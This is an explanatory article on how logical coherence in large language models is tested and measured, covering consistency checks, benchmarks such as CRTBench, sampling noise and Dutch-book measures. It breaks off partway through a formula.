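# Testing and enforcing logical coherence in large language models before high-stakes use

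## What does it mean for a language model to be logically coherent?

A language model is logically coherent if its answers to related questions could all be true, or rational, together. People now ask language models about patients, contracts and future events, often with several questions about the same matter. Each answer can look plausible on its own even when the answers contradict each other.

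Suppose a clinician asks a model three questions about a patient's record before surgery. The model answers that the patient takes warfarin, that warfarin is an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), and that the patient does not take an anticoagulant. The last answer is plausible on its own, so a surgeon who saw only that answer would accept it, but it cannot be true if the other two are. Testing for coherence is attractive because it can reveal such a mistake without an answer key, which here would be the patient's record. Unlike an answer key, however, the test does not show which answer is wrong, and the mistake could just as well be the answer that the patient takes warfarin.

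### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes this choice as a weighted lottery. If "Yes" has probability 0.9 and "No" has 0.1, the software picks "No" about one time in ten.

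The user can change the odds. The model first gives each token $k$ a score $x_k$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" scores 2.2 points higher. The same model then answers "No" about one time in ten at temperature $T=1$, one in eighty at $T=0.5$, and one in four at $T=2$. Researchers call the whole procedure for drawing an answer (prompt, answer format, sampling settings) the elicitation. A coherence score therefore describes a model under a particular elicitation rather than the model alone.

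A model starts each new conversation in the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. If the clinician asks about anticoagulants in a new window, the input doesn't include the earlier answer about warfarin unless other software adds it. Within one conversation, the earlier answer is part of the input, so the model can match it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask each question separately, so the model has no earlier answer to copy.

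Training does little to make up for this because, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, the standard objectives score each answer separately. The model receives no extra penalty when two answers conflict.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check is a known relation between questions, paired with the relation that their answers must then satisfy. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the idea for cases where nobody can verify the answers themselves. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to question $x$, $R$ for the relation on questions and $S$ for the relation on answers. The model passes the check if

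$$R(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies S(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

The check is fair only if the true answers satisfy $S$ whenever the questions satisfy $R$, whatever the true answers are. A violation occurs when the questions satisfy $R$ but the model's answers do not satisfy $S$. Since the true answers do satisfy $S$, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong, though the check doesn't identify which one.

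Four basic relations between statements cover many cases. Below, P is "the patient takes warfarin", Q is "the patient takes an anticoagulant", and $F$ is the probability that the model gives to a statement. Paleka and colleagues use the same probability conditions for negation, paraphrase and implication.

| Check | Questions | Yes-or-no answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P, not-P | exactly one "yes" | $F(P)+F(\neg P)=1$ |
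| Paraphrase | P, and P in other words | the same answer | $F(P)=F(P')$ |
| Implication | P, Q | never "yes" to P and "no" to Q | $F(P)\le F(Q)$ |
| Contraposition | not-Q, not-P | never "yes" to not-Q and "no" to not-P | $F(\neg Q)\le F(\neg P)$ |

Let P be "the patient is on warfarin" and Q be "the patient is on an anticoagulant". Warfarin is an anticoagulant, so P implies Q, and a coherent model cannot give P a higher probability than Q. The reverse implication does not hold, so a model is still coherent if it judges Q true and P false for a patient who is on heparin instead.

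The contraposition check is redundant for a model that always passes the negation check, but it can catch new errors in other models. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to P (warfarin), 0.7 to Q (anticoagulant), 0.2 to not-P and 0.4 to not-Q. It passes the implication check, since 0.6 is below 0.7. But it gives "no anticoagulant" twice the probability of "no warfarin", which is impossible if "no anticoagulant" guarantees "no warfarin". A tester who asked only the positively worded questions would miss this error.

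The implication from P to Q depends on a fact of pharmacology, which either the model or the tester must supply. In the opening example, the model supplied it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses triples of the same kind, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and counts a triple only if the model accepts the first two statements. If a model denied that blackbirds are birds, that triple would be excluded rather than counted as a failure. If the tester supplies the fact instead, a model with false but perfectly coherent views about warfarin also gets a violation. Both designs are defensible, but they measure slightly different things.

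The relation $R$ also has to hold between the questions, and this is easy to get wrong. "Has the patient stopped taking warfarin?" is not the negation of "Is the patient taking warfarin?", because the correct answer to both is no if the patient never took it. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the related questions, then used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended structure.

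### Four things that coherence is not

People who ask for coherence most often want accuracy, but a coherent model can be wrong. If a patient takes warfarin, a model that says the patient takes no warfarin and no anticoagulant of any kind is coherent, but its mistake could still lead to bleeding. True answers cannot contradict each other, so every contradiction contains at least one error, and contradictions with no answers in common contain separate errors. A highly skilled but imperfect system can still be incoherent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, on 200,000 positions where rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

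A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% should be true. A calibrated model can still be incoherent, even about negations. Suppose 100 patients have an operation and 50 bleed. When asked whether each patient will bleed, the model gives a probability of 0.5 every time. When asked in a separate call whether each patient will *avoid* bleeding, it gives 0.9 for fifty patients, of whom 45 avoid it, and 0.1 for the other fifty, of whom 5 do. Every stated probability matches its frequency exactly, but each patient's two probabilities add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1, so every pair fails the negation check.

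A model can give the same answers on every run and still be incoherent. At a temperature near zero, the clinician could ask the three questions a thousand times and get the same contradictory answers of yes, yes and no each time. Asking one question twice is the limiting case of the paraphrase check, so a model whose answers change from run to run does have a kind of coherence problem. But this consistency depends partly on the user's sampling settings. Keeling and Street note that a sampling rule narrow enough to keep only the most probable tokens all but guarantees consistent answers, whatever the underlying probabilities.

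The confusion with majority-vote decoding is mostly a matter of names. Majority-vote decoding means sampling several answers to one question and keeping the commonest, and papers often call it "self-consistency". It steadies the answer to each question taken singly. It can also manufacture a contradiction that no single run contained. Suppose three runs each answer three questions about a patient, and each run is coherent:

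| | Takes warfarin? | Takes ibuprofen? | Takes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Run 2 | yes | no | no |
| Run 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The combination raises the risk of bleeding, but the voted answer is that it does not. Legal scholars knew this pattern as the "doctrinal paradox" long before language models. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the observation to Kornhauser and Sager in 1986 and gives an example in which most judges find that there was a valid contract, most find that the defendant broke it, and most find the defendant not liable, although every judge is consistent. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that the same thing can happen with more premises. If anything, the problem is worse for sampled answers than for judges, because when each question is sent in its own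 calls, there are no coherent individuals behind the votes.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models at all?

A language model that gives contradictory answers is irrational only if norms of rationality apply to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *arational* things, such as a toaster, to which these norms don't apply, from *irrational* things, which are subject to the norms but fail to meet them.

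They argue that a model that has only been pre-trained to predict text belongs in the same category as the toaster. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream is not. The internal states of a pre-trained model are judged instead by how well they help predict the training text, and the people who wrote that text contradict one another. A model that gives high probability to both a statement and its negation may therefore be reproducing its data faithfully. Humans, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

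Hofweber and colleagues reach a different conclusion about fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is a later stage of training that adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters reward truthfulness among other things. They hold that the model's internal states can thereby acquire truth as an aim, and that these states should then be coherent. Since the chatbots people use are fine-tuned, the model in the clinic would be under this norm. They acknowledge a weak point in the argument, which is that raters reward what they *believe* to be true.

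One argument for coherent probabilities uses a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. It can be illustrated with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. A model that gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation scores 0.26 whichever is true, while giving 0.5 to each scores 0.25. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever the outcomes are. Anyone who wants accurate probabilities therefore has a reason to make them coherent.

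The argument needs the model to have credences, or degrees of belief, in the first place. Hofweber and colleagues define them from next-token probabilities. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every way of assenting, $as(p)$, and of every way of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and take

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

Keeling and Street reject this ratio because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's hedging fits its credence. Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to answer. The probabilities shift when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so any formula of this type favours one wording arbitrarily. They conclude that credences in language models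 are plausible but unproven, and that even if they exist, current methods may not be measuring them. A tester would log the same shift as a violation of the paraphrase check, but it is also evidence that the model may have no credence to be incoherent.

Philosophers in the tradition of Donald Davidson hold that coherence is part of what it takes to have beliefs at all. If a model's answers contradicted each other everywhere, there would be no grounds for attributing any beliefs to it. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. All four come in degrees. The coherence condition can rule out candidates that at first appear accurate. Other researchers had trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activations,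 and it was more than 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the classifier had not found a representation of truth.

They also warn that coherence alone is too weak, since "true in some imaginary world" is a coherent property. According to *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026), Davidson likewise required a belief system to be constrained by a shared world as well as coherent.

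If coherence comes in degrees, we can try to measure how much of it current models have. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well a single belief holds up across a model's wider belief system. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are and 0.71 for beliefs about what medicines treat. The score seems to measure something real, because among beliefs with the same probability, the lower-scoring ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

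Stronger models do better on a related test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each case in three sets of 500. One set concerned whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, another whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and the third how a social science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer one number per case, a supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

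This is good evidence that a capable model's answers are related to one another, but weaker evidence that they are *logically* coherent. All 16 prompts for a case concern the same event, so the experiment does not test implications between different statements. A model can also contradict itself systematically and still be predictable. Weaker models, for example, often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt framed the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were unchanged, and an observer who knows this can predict the difference. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open.

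One of their side experiments bears on whose beliefs should cohere. They had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probabilities after each stretch of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to set aside whether a model's beliefs are real ones. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that these quasi-beliefs belong to something tied to a thread of conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, three contradictory answers from three separate calls are a disagreement among three quasi-agents, each of which may be coherent.

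The practical case for testing coherence needs no theory of belief. People combine a model's answers and act on the combination. If the answers cannot all be true, some of those actions rest on a falsehood. A printed drug guide has no beliefs, but a pharmacist would stop using one that classed warfarin as an anticoagulant on one page and not on another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that words need in order to mean anything, yet they grant that readers can acquire true beliefs from the output. Readers can acquire contradictory beliefs in the same way. Fluri and colleagues conclude, without mentioning belief, that a model that often contradicts itself should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions, even if the contradictions come from sampling noise alone.

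The practical case for coherence also narrows what needs testing, because nobody relies on all of a model's possible answers at once. Two strangers can get opposite answers about free will without harm. The contradictions that matter are among answers that somebody will use together, and in a hospital those answers can come from different calls to the model, made days apart by different staff.

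## How are contradictions between a model's yes-or-no answers found?

A tester finds contradictions by asking a model several versions of one question, working out how the answers must logically be related, and checking whether they are. Software engineers used this method on other programs long before applying it to language models.

Metamorphic testing finds bugs without an oracle, which is a source of correct answers, by checking whether a program's answers are related as they should be. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed and named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network, whose answer is hard to check because checking means solving the same problem again. They suggested running the program a second time with the start and destination swapped. If the network has no one-way links, the two distances must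 be equal, so a difference reveals a bug. One relation can serve for millions of automatically generated tests, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes, and Meta, NASA and Google have all used the method. It suits language models because their answers are often hard to check. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on three models, using 36 relations.

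### Building a question family

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to elementary logic. For their benchmark, CRTBench, they wrote 350 base questions, 50 in each of seven areas of reasoning, and checked the answers by hand. They then used fixed rules to produce four variants of each, which makes 1,750 questions in all. A base question and its variants form a question family. This one follows their pattern, with a medical example in place of theirs:

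| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | If a patient takes warfarin, the patient needs blood tests. Ann takes warfarin. Does Ann need blood tests? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If a patient does not need blood tests, the patient does not take warfarin. Ann takes warfarin. Does Ann need blood tests? | Yes |
| Double negation | (Premises as in the base.) Is it not the case that Ann does not need blood tests? | Yes |
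| Negation flip | (Premises as in the base.) Does Ann not need blood tests? | No |
| Passive voice | (Premises as in the base.) Are blood tests needed by Ann? | Yes |

The passive version is a control because it changes the wording but not the logic. Some families use other rules, such as De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "at least one is not") or rules for rewriting "all" and "some".

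The next step is to verify that each variant has the intended relation to the base question, because a rule cannot guarantee this. "Birds fly" is true in ordinary English even though penguins don't, but its contrapositive, "things that do not fly are not birds", is false. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on sentences of this type and found that most either treated them as having no exceptions or failed to distinguish a reasonable presumption from a strict deduction. A tester who starts from such a sentence would not know how to interpret a violation.

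CRTBench's questions have a few problems. One base question says that all dogs are mammals and that a certain animal is a mammal, then asks whether that animal is necessarily a dog. Its "negation flip" asks whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The correct answer to both is no. A model that answered no and then yes would be wrong, but it would not have contradicted itself, because "not necessarily a dog" and "certainly not a dog" can both be true. Negative questions are also hard to answer in one word. A "yes" to "Does Ann not need blood tests?" leaves it unclear whether Ann needs them, so some failures on negated questions could be misunderstandings about the word "yes". Asking whether a quoted statement is true or false would avoid this. Gu and Chen inspected their question families by hand and revised the faulty ones, but they did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed.

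Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, reduce the risk by transforming formulas instead of sentences. They start from problems written in both English and first-order logic, a formal language with exact rules for "all", "some", "not" and "if". A program uses a law of equivalence to rewrite the formula, and a language model translates the result back into English. They audited 360 of the violations their test reported and found four in which the translation had changed the meaning and one in which software had misread the answer. The true number of errors may be somewhat higher, because a language model screened the 360 first and people checked only the 54 it flagged.

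Each question then goes to the model in a separate call. Gu and Chen's prompt asked for exactly one of "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a short program extracted the answer from the reply. A program that misreads a long reply can also create false contradictions, but this one failed on only five answers, all from one model, and Gu and Chen excluded them.

The two benchmarks score answers differently. Zhou and colleagues count a violation whenever two equivalent questions get different answers, which requires no answer key. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers match the key. Their "family consistency" therefore measures accuracy as well as coherence, and a model that gave five consistent but wrong answers would fail.

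### What CRTBench found

In Gu and Chen's April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. The larger GPT-5.4 had the same base accuracy but got all five right in 86.6% of families. The best result, 96.9%, came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model specialised for step-by-step reasoning.

Part of the gap between the two scores is expected, because errors on individual questions accumulate across a family. A model that is right 97% of the time on unrelated questions will get five in a row right only $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$ of the time. If the questions are logically related, the other 14% of families would still contain contradictions, but an ordinary error rate would be enough to explain them. The last column below applies the same calculation to each model's base accuracy.

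| Model | Base questions correct | All five correct | All five, if errors were independent and equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
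| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

Five of the seven rows are above the independence figure, and the two GPT-5.4 models without reasoning are below it. In the five higher rows, errors cluster in the same families, so those models contradict themselves less often than their base accuracy alone would predict.

GPT-5.4-mini got only 4 of the 350 base questions wrong but failed 139 families, so in at least 135 families it answered the base question correctly and got a variant wrong. Most of the failures came from double negation and contrapositives. The model answered both the base question and the variant correctly in 84.6% of families for double negation and 72.4% for contrapositives, compared with 98.7% for the passive version and 94.6% for negation flips. If failures on different variants were independent, these rates would leave about 59% of families with that set of variants fully correct,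 which is close to the 60.3% that Gu and Chen observed over all families. So the low family score doesn't point to a weakness in keeping answers consistent beyond the model's greater difficulty with double negation and contrapositives.

### Why more reasoning helped with negation and hurt with quantifiers

GPT-5.4 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. When Gu and Chen raised it from none to high, family consistency stayed at exactly 86.6%. Underneath, a great deal had changed:

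| Area (50 families each) | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Three other areas | 94–100% | unchanged |

The model gained 36 families in the first three areas and lost 36 in the fourth.

The gain on nested negation is fairly easy to understand. The answer to "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are not mammals?" depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even. A model that reasons first can cancel them in pairs, while a model that must answer immediately has to get the count right in one step. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because telling the models to think step by step had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by 1.4 percentage points and GPT-5.4's did not change (although gains and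 losses could have offset each other here as well). Gu and Chen leave open whether the difference lies in how OpenAI trained the reasoning mode.

On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with high reasoning. All 119 of those answers were wrong and the other 131 were right, so every error with high reasoning was a failure to commit to an answer rather than a reversed answer. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging.

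A model that hedged on every version of a question would at least be coherent, so the distribution of hedges matters. The model hedged on 38 of the 50 double negations, 26 of the 50 quantifier rewrites, 26 of the 50 negation flips and 24 of the 50 base questions, but on only 5 of the 50 questions of the remaining type. Each family has one question of each type, so the model hedged on all five questions in at most 5 families. In at least 35 of the 40 failed families, it answered both that the premises settle the matter and that they don't.

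It is less clear why the model hedged. One possible reason, which Gu and Chen do not test, is that logic and ordinary speech treat "all" differently. In ordinary speech, "All the patients on ward 3 take warfarin" normally suggests that there are patients on ward 3. In modern logic, the sentence is true even if the ward has no patients, so it does not follow that at least one patient there takes warfarin. If some of the benchmark's questions rely on the everyday reading, a model that thinks longer may notice the missing premise. That would excuse some of the hedges, but not hedging on one version of a question while answering an equivalent one.

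### Contradictions on harder problems

CRTBench's base questions are easy for these models. Zhou and colleagues used harder logic problems, of which their six models solved 65% to 74%, and found more contradictions. This would be expected if models contradict themselves more when they are less sure of the answer. Across 3,091 pairs of equivalent problems, the two answers differed in 20.8% of pairs for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six, 26.8% for GPT-5.2, and 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, the worst. In another 14% to 22% of pairs, depending on the model, both answers were wrong but agreed, so no test of this kind can catch those errors.

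Zhou and colleagues used 20 rules, and the rate of violations varied with the kind of rule. Reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises caused the fewest violations, 16.3% on average. Rewriting a premise by a law of logic caused 24.8%. Consistently replacing names and properties with fresh symbols caused 33.1%, although it doesn't change which conclusions follow. In one case a model correctly judged a conclusion about text-summarisation software to be true, then answered "unknown" when arbitrary letters replaced the technical terms. Errors like this suggest that the models use the meanings of words as a shortcut to the answer. Changing the conclusion, for example by adding "or five times five equals one", caused the most violations, 33.8%. That addition doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows, but it is very odd, and the oddity alone might have caused the errors.

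### Separating contradiction from noise

A model may give conflicting answers even when asked the same question twice, so a conflict between its answers to two different questions may not be a failure of logic. To check for this, a tester can repeat every question several times, word for word, and measure how often the model's answers differ.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability $a$ to one question and with probability $b$ to an equivalent question. If the tester samples one answer to each, they conflict with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Two answers to the first question conflict with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two answers to the second with probability $2b(1-b)$. Subtracting the average of these two noise rates leaves a simple remainder:

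$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)-\big[a(1-a)+b(1-b)\big]=(a-b)^2$$

The remainder is zero exactly when rewording the question doesn't change the chance of a "yes". If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, the answers conflict 18% of the time, all of it due to noise. If $b$ drops to 0.5, they conflict 50% of the time, and 16 of those 50 percentage points are due to the wording.

Gu and Chen, like Zhou and colleagues, tried to avoid noise by setting the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Commercial models still vary at that setting, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *GYROval* (2026) reports that when the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model at temperature zero, it got 80 different replies. The replies differed because the model's arithmetic depends slightly on how many requests the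 hardware processes together. When the lab removed that dependence, all 1,000 replies were identical. In reasoning models, a tiny rounding difference near the start can grow into a different chain of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. This has far fewer chances to happen in a one-word answer than in a long reply. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also finds that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and matters mainly between 0.2 and 0.8.

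Testing at temperature zero also exaggerates small differences. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.55 for one version of a question and 0.45 for another. At temperature zero, with no rounding noise, the model contradicts itself every time. At temperature one, the two versions conflict 50.5% of the time, but each version conflicts with itself 49.5% of the time, so only one percentage point is due to the wording. The model is close to undecided on both versions, but a score at temperature zero makes this look like a firm contradiction. *GYROval* cites a similar warning from the researcher Miller, who advises against testing at temperature zero. But if a hospital runs its model at temperature zero, its staff will see the contradiction consistently. A tester should therefore measure at that setting too, and repeat the questions at a higher temperature to learn whether the model is close to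 undecided.

Repeating a question controls for sampling noise but not for a model's general sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every deliberate change with a neutral rewording that alters about as many words.

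Neutral rewording can have an even larger effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with random sampling switched off, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. These conflicts are violations too, but they mean that an apparent failure on contraposition or negation may be due to the change in wording.

CRTBench's passive-voice control allows a rough comparison between logical rewriting and surface rewording. GPT-5.4-mini scored 26 percentage points lower on contrapositives than on the passive versions, so the logic clearly mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was about one point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on contrapositives. Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewriting, not surface rewording, drives inconsistency, but their data support this strongly for GPT-5.4-mini and hardly at all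 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control is also imperfect, because putting a question in the passive usually changes fewer words than rewriting a premise.

### Humanity's First Exam

The models in CRTBench are no longer the strongest available. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer ones, using a design with built-in repetition. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. A family qualified only if at least three out of four people solved its first prompt.

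Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to every prompt and calculated the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. A single wrong answer among the six lowers this chance to one third. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all sixteen drawn answers would be correct.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at all four prompts |
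|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Much of the drop is again due to arithmetic. If each try by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it fails nearly every time.

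Repeating each prompt six times shows whether a model fails it every time or only sometimes. Averaged across the models, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the shortfall. More sampling would not help with prompts that a model always fails. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its group of four. For Gemini 4 Carbon, treating the four prompts as independent predicts 77.4%, while the actual figure was 80.5%.

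A model can score low on this exam without contradicting itself. The variants change names, details or layouts, and their correct answers can differ, so a model that miscounts the objects in one picture and counts correctly in another has made an error but not a contradiction. Only the repeated prompts test for contradiction directly. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and on families that contained only text, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. The benchmark is also harder than everyday use because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail. The results for current models show that a single-try score of 97% can hide both unstable answers and a small set of stable errors, which can be distinguished only by repeating the prompts.

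### Reading probabilities instead of answers

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a model that barely favours "yes" from one that is nearly certain. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) use the model's token probabilities instead in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. In their test suite, ProbCT, a tester writes a logical rule, and general-purpose software calculates how well the probabilities satisfy it. Richardson and colleagues call this approach declarative because the tester only has to state the rule.

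Take the rule that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. The model sees "A golden retriever is a" and assigns a probability to "dog" and another to "mammal" as the next word. Both may be small simply because many words could follow, so the program first scales them up according to how many plausible continuations there are. Call the results $p$ for "dog" and $q$ for "mammal". The program then lists every combination of true and false, keeps those that satisfy the rule, and adds up their probabilities as if the two events were independent. Only "dog" true and "mammal" false breaks the rule, so the score is

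$$1-p(1-q)$$

If $p$ and $q$ were both one half, the score would be 0.75, because three of the four combinations satisfy the rule. The model passes if its score is higher. If the rule is that exactly one of two statements is true, as with a statement and its negation, the chance score is 0.5. A model scores above 0.5 only if one probability is above one half and the other is below.

Richardson and colleagues took facts from two public databases, filtered the resulting examples with a language model, and tested 12 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The models passed the negation test on only 16% to 23% of examples. In roughly four out of five examples, a model rated the same word plausible after both "is a" and "is not a", or implausible after both. Other ways of scaling the probabilities gave similarly poor results. On a test of whether a place can be in two countries, however,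 a different scaling raised the largest Gemma model's pass rate from roughly 20% to 59%.

Surprisingly, larger models did worse on implication. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the pass rate fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest, and pass rates also fell with size in the Llama and Qwen families. Larger models gave specific words like "dog" a higher probability than broader words like "mammal". Taken at face value, this breaks the rule that a statement cannot be more probable than what it implies.

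But a next-word probability measures what a writer is likely to put next, and people seldom write "mammal" where "dog" would do. A model that has learned this predicts text better, and its preference for "dog" does not show that it has failed to learn that dogs are mammals. The scaling step cannot fix this, because both words complete the same sentence and so get the same adjustment, leaving "dog" with the higher score. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

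The pass mark also doesn't reliably separate coherent models from incoherent ones. A model with $p=0.3$ and $q=0.2$ is incoherent but passes with a score of 0.76. A model with both at 0.5 is coherent but fails, because its score of 0.75 does not exceed the chance score. The cause is the assumption of independence, which ignores that every dog is a mammal.

All 12 models had only been pre-trained, and Hofweber and colleagues compare such models to a toaster. ProbCT is therefore better evidence about what pre-training teaches than about the chatbots people consult. A tester can ask a chatbot to state probabilities in its answers and check them against each other, as researchers do with forecasts.

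## How is incoherence in a model's probability estimates measured?

Two yes-or-no answers either contradict each other or they don't, but probability estimates can be incoherent to different degrees. A model that gives 0.50 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation is slightly incoherent, and a model that gives 0.9 to both is much more so. Researchers therefore want to measure the degree of incoherence, preferably in a way that works for any set of related questions. The usual measure is how much money someone could be certain to win by betting against the model.

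### De Finetti's theorem

Each probability a model states can be treated as a price. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.6, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true is priced at 60 cents, and anyone may buy it from the model or sell it to the model at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair by the model's own probabilities, that together lose the model money whatever happens.

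In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if some probability measure extends it. A measure extends the set if it divides a total of 1 among all possible outcomes so that the probability given to each statement equals the sum over the outcomes in which that statement is true.

Half of the theorem is easy to see, because if such a spread exists, every bet has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make money in every case. The other half, that a Dutch book exists whenever the spread does not, makes the theorem useful for testing. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, if a model's answers allow no Dutch book, they will pass any other test of coherence.

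Finding the best Dutch book is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. Number the statements $i$ and the possible cases $j$. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true in case $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the model's probability. The bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ for each statement, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The largest profit that the bettor can guarantee is

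$$L(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The inner part is the profit in the worst case. The stakes need a limit because doubling every bet would double the profit.

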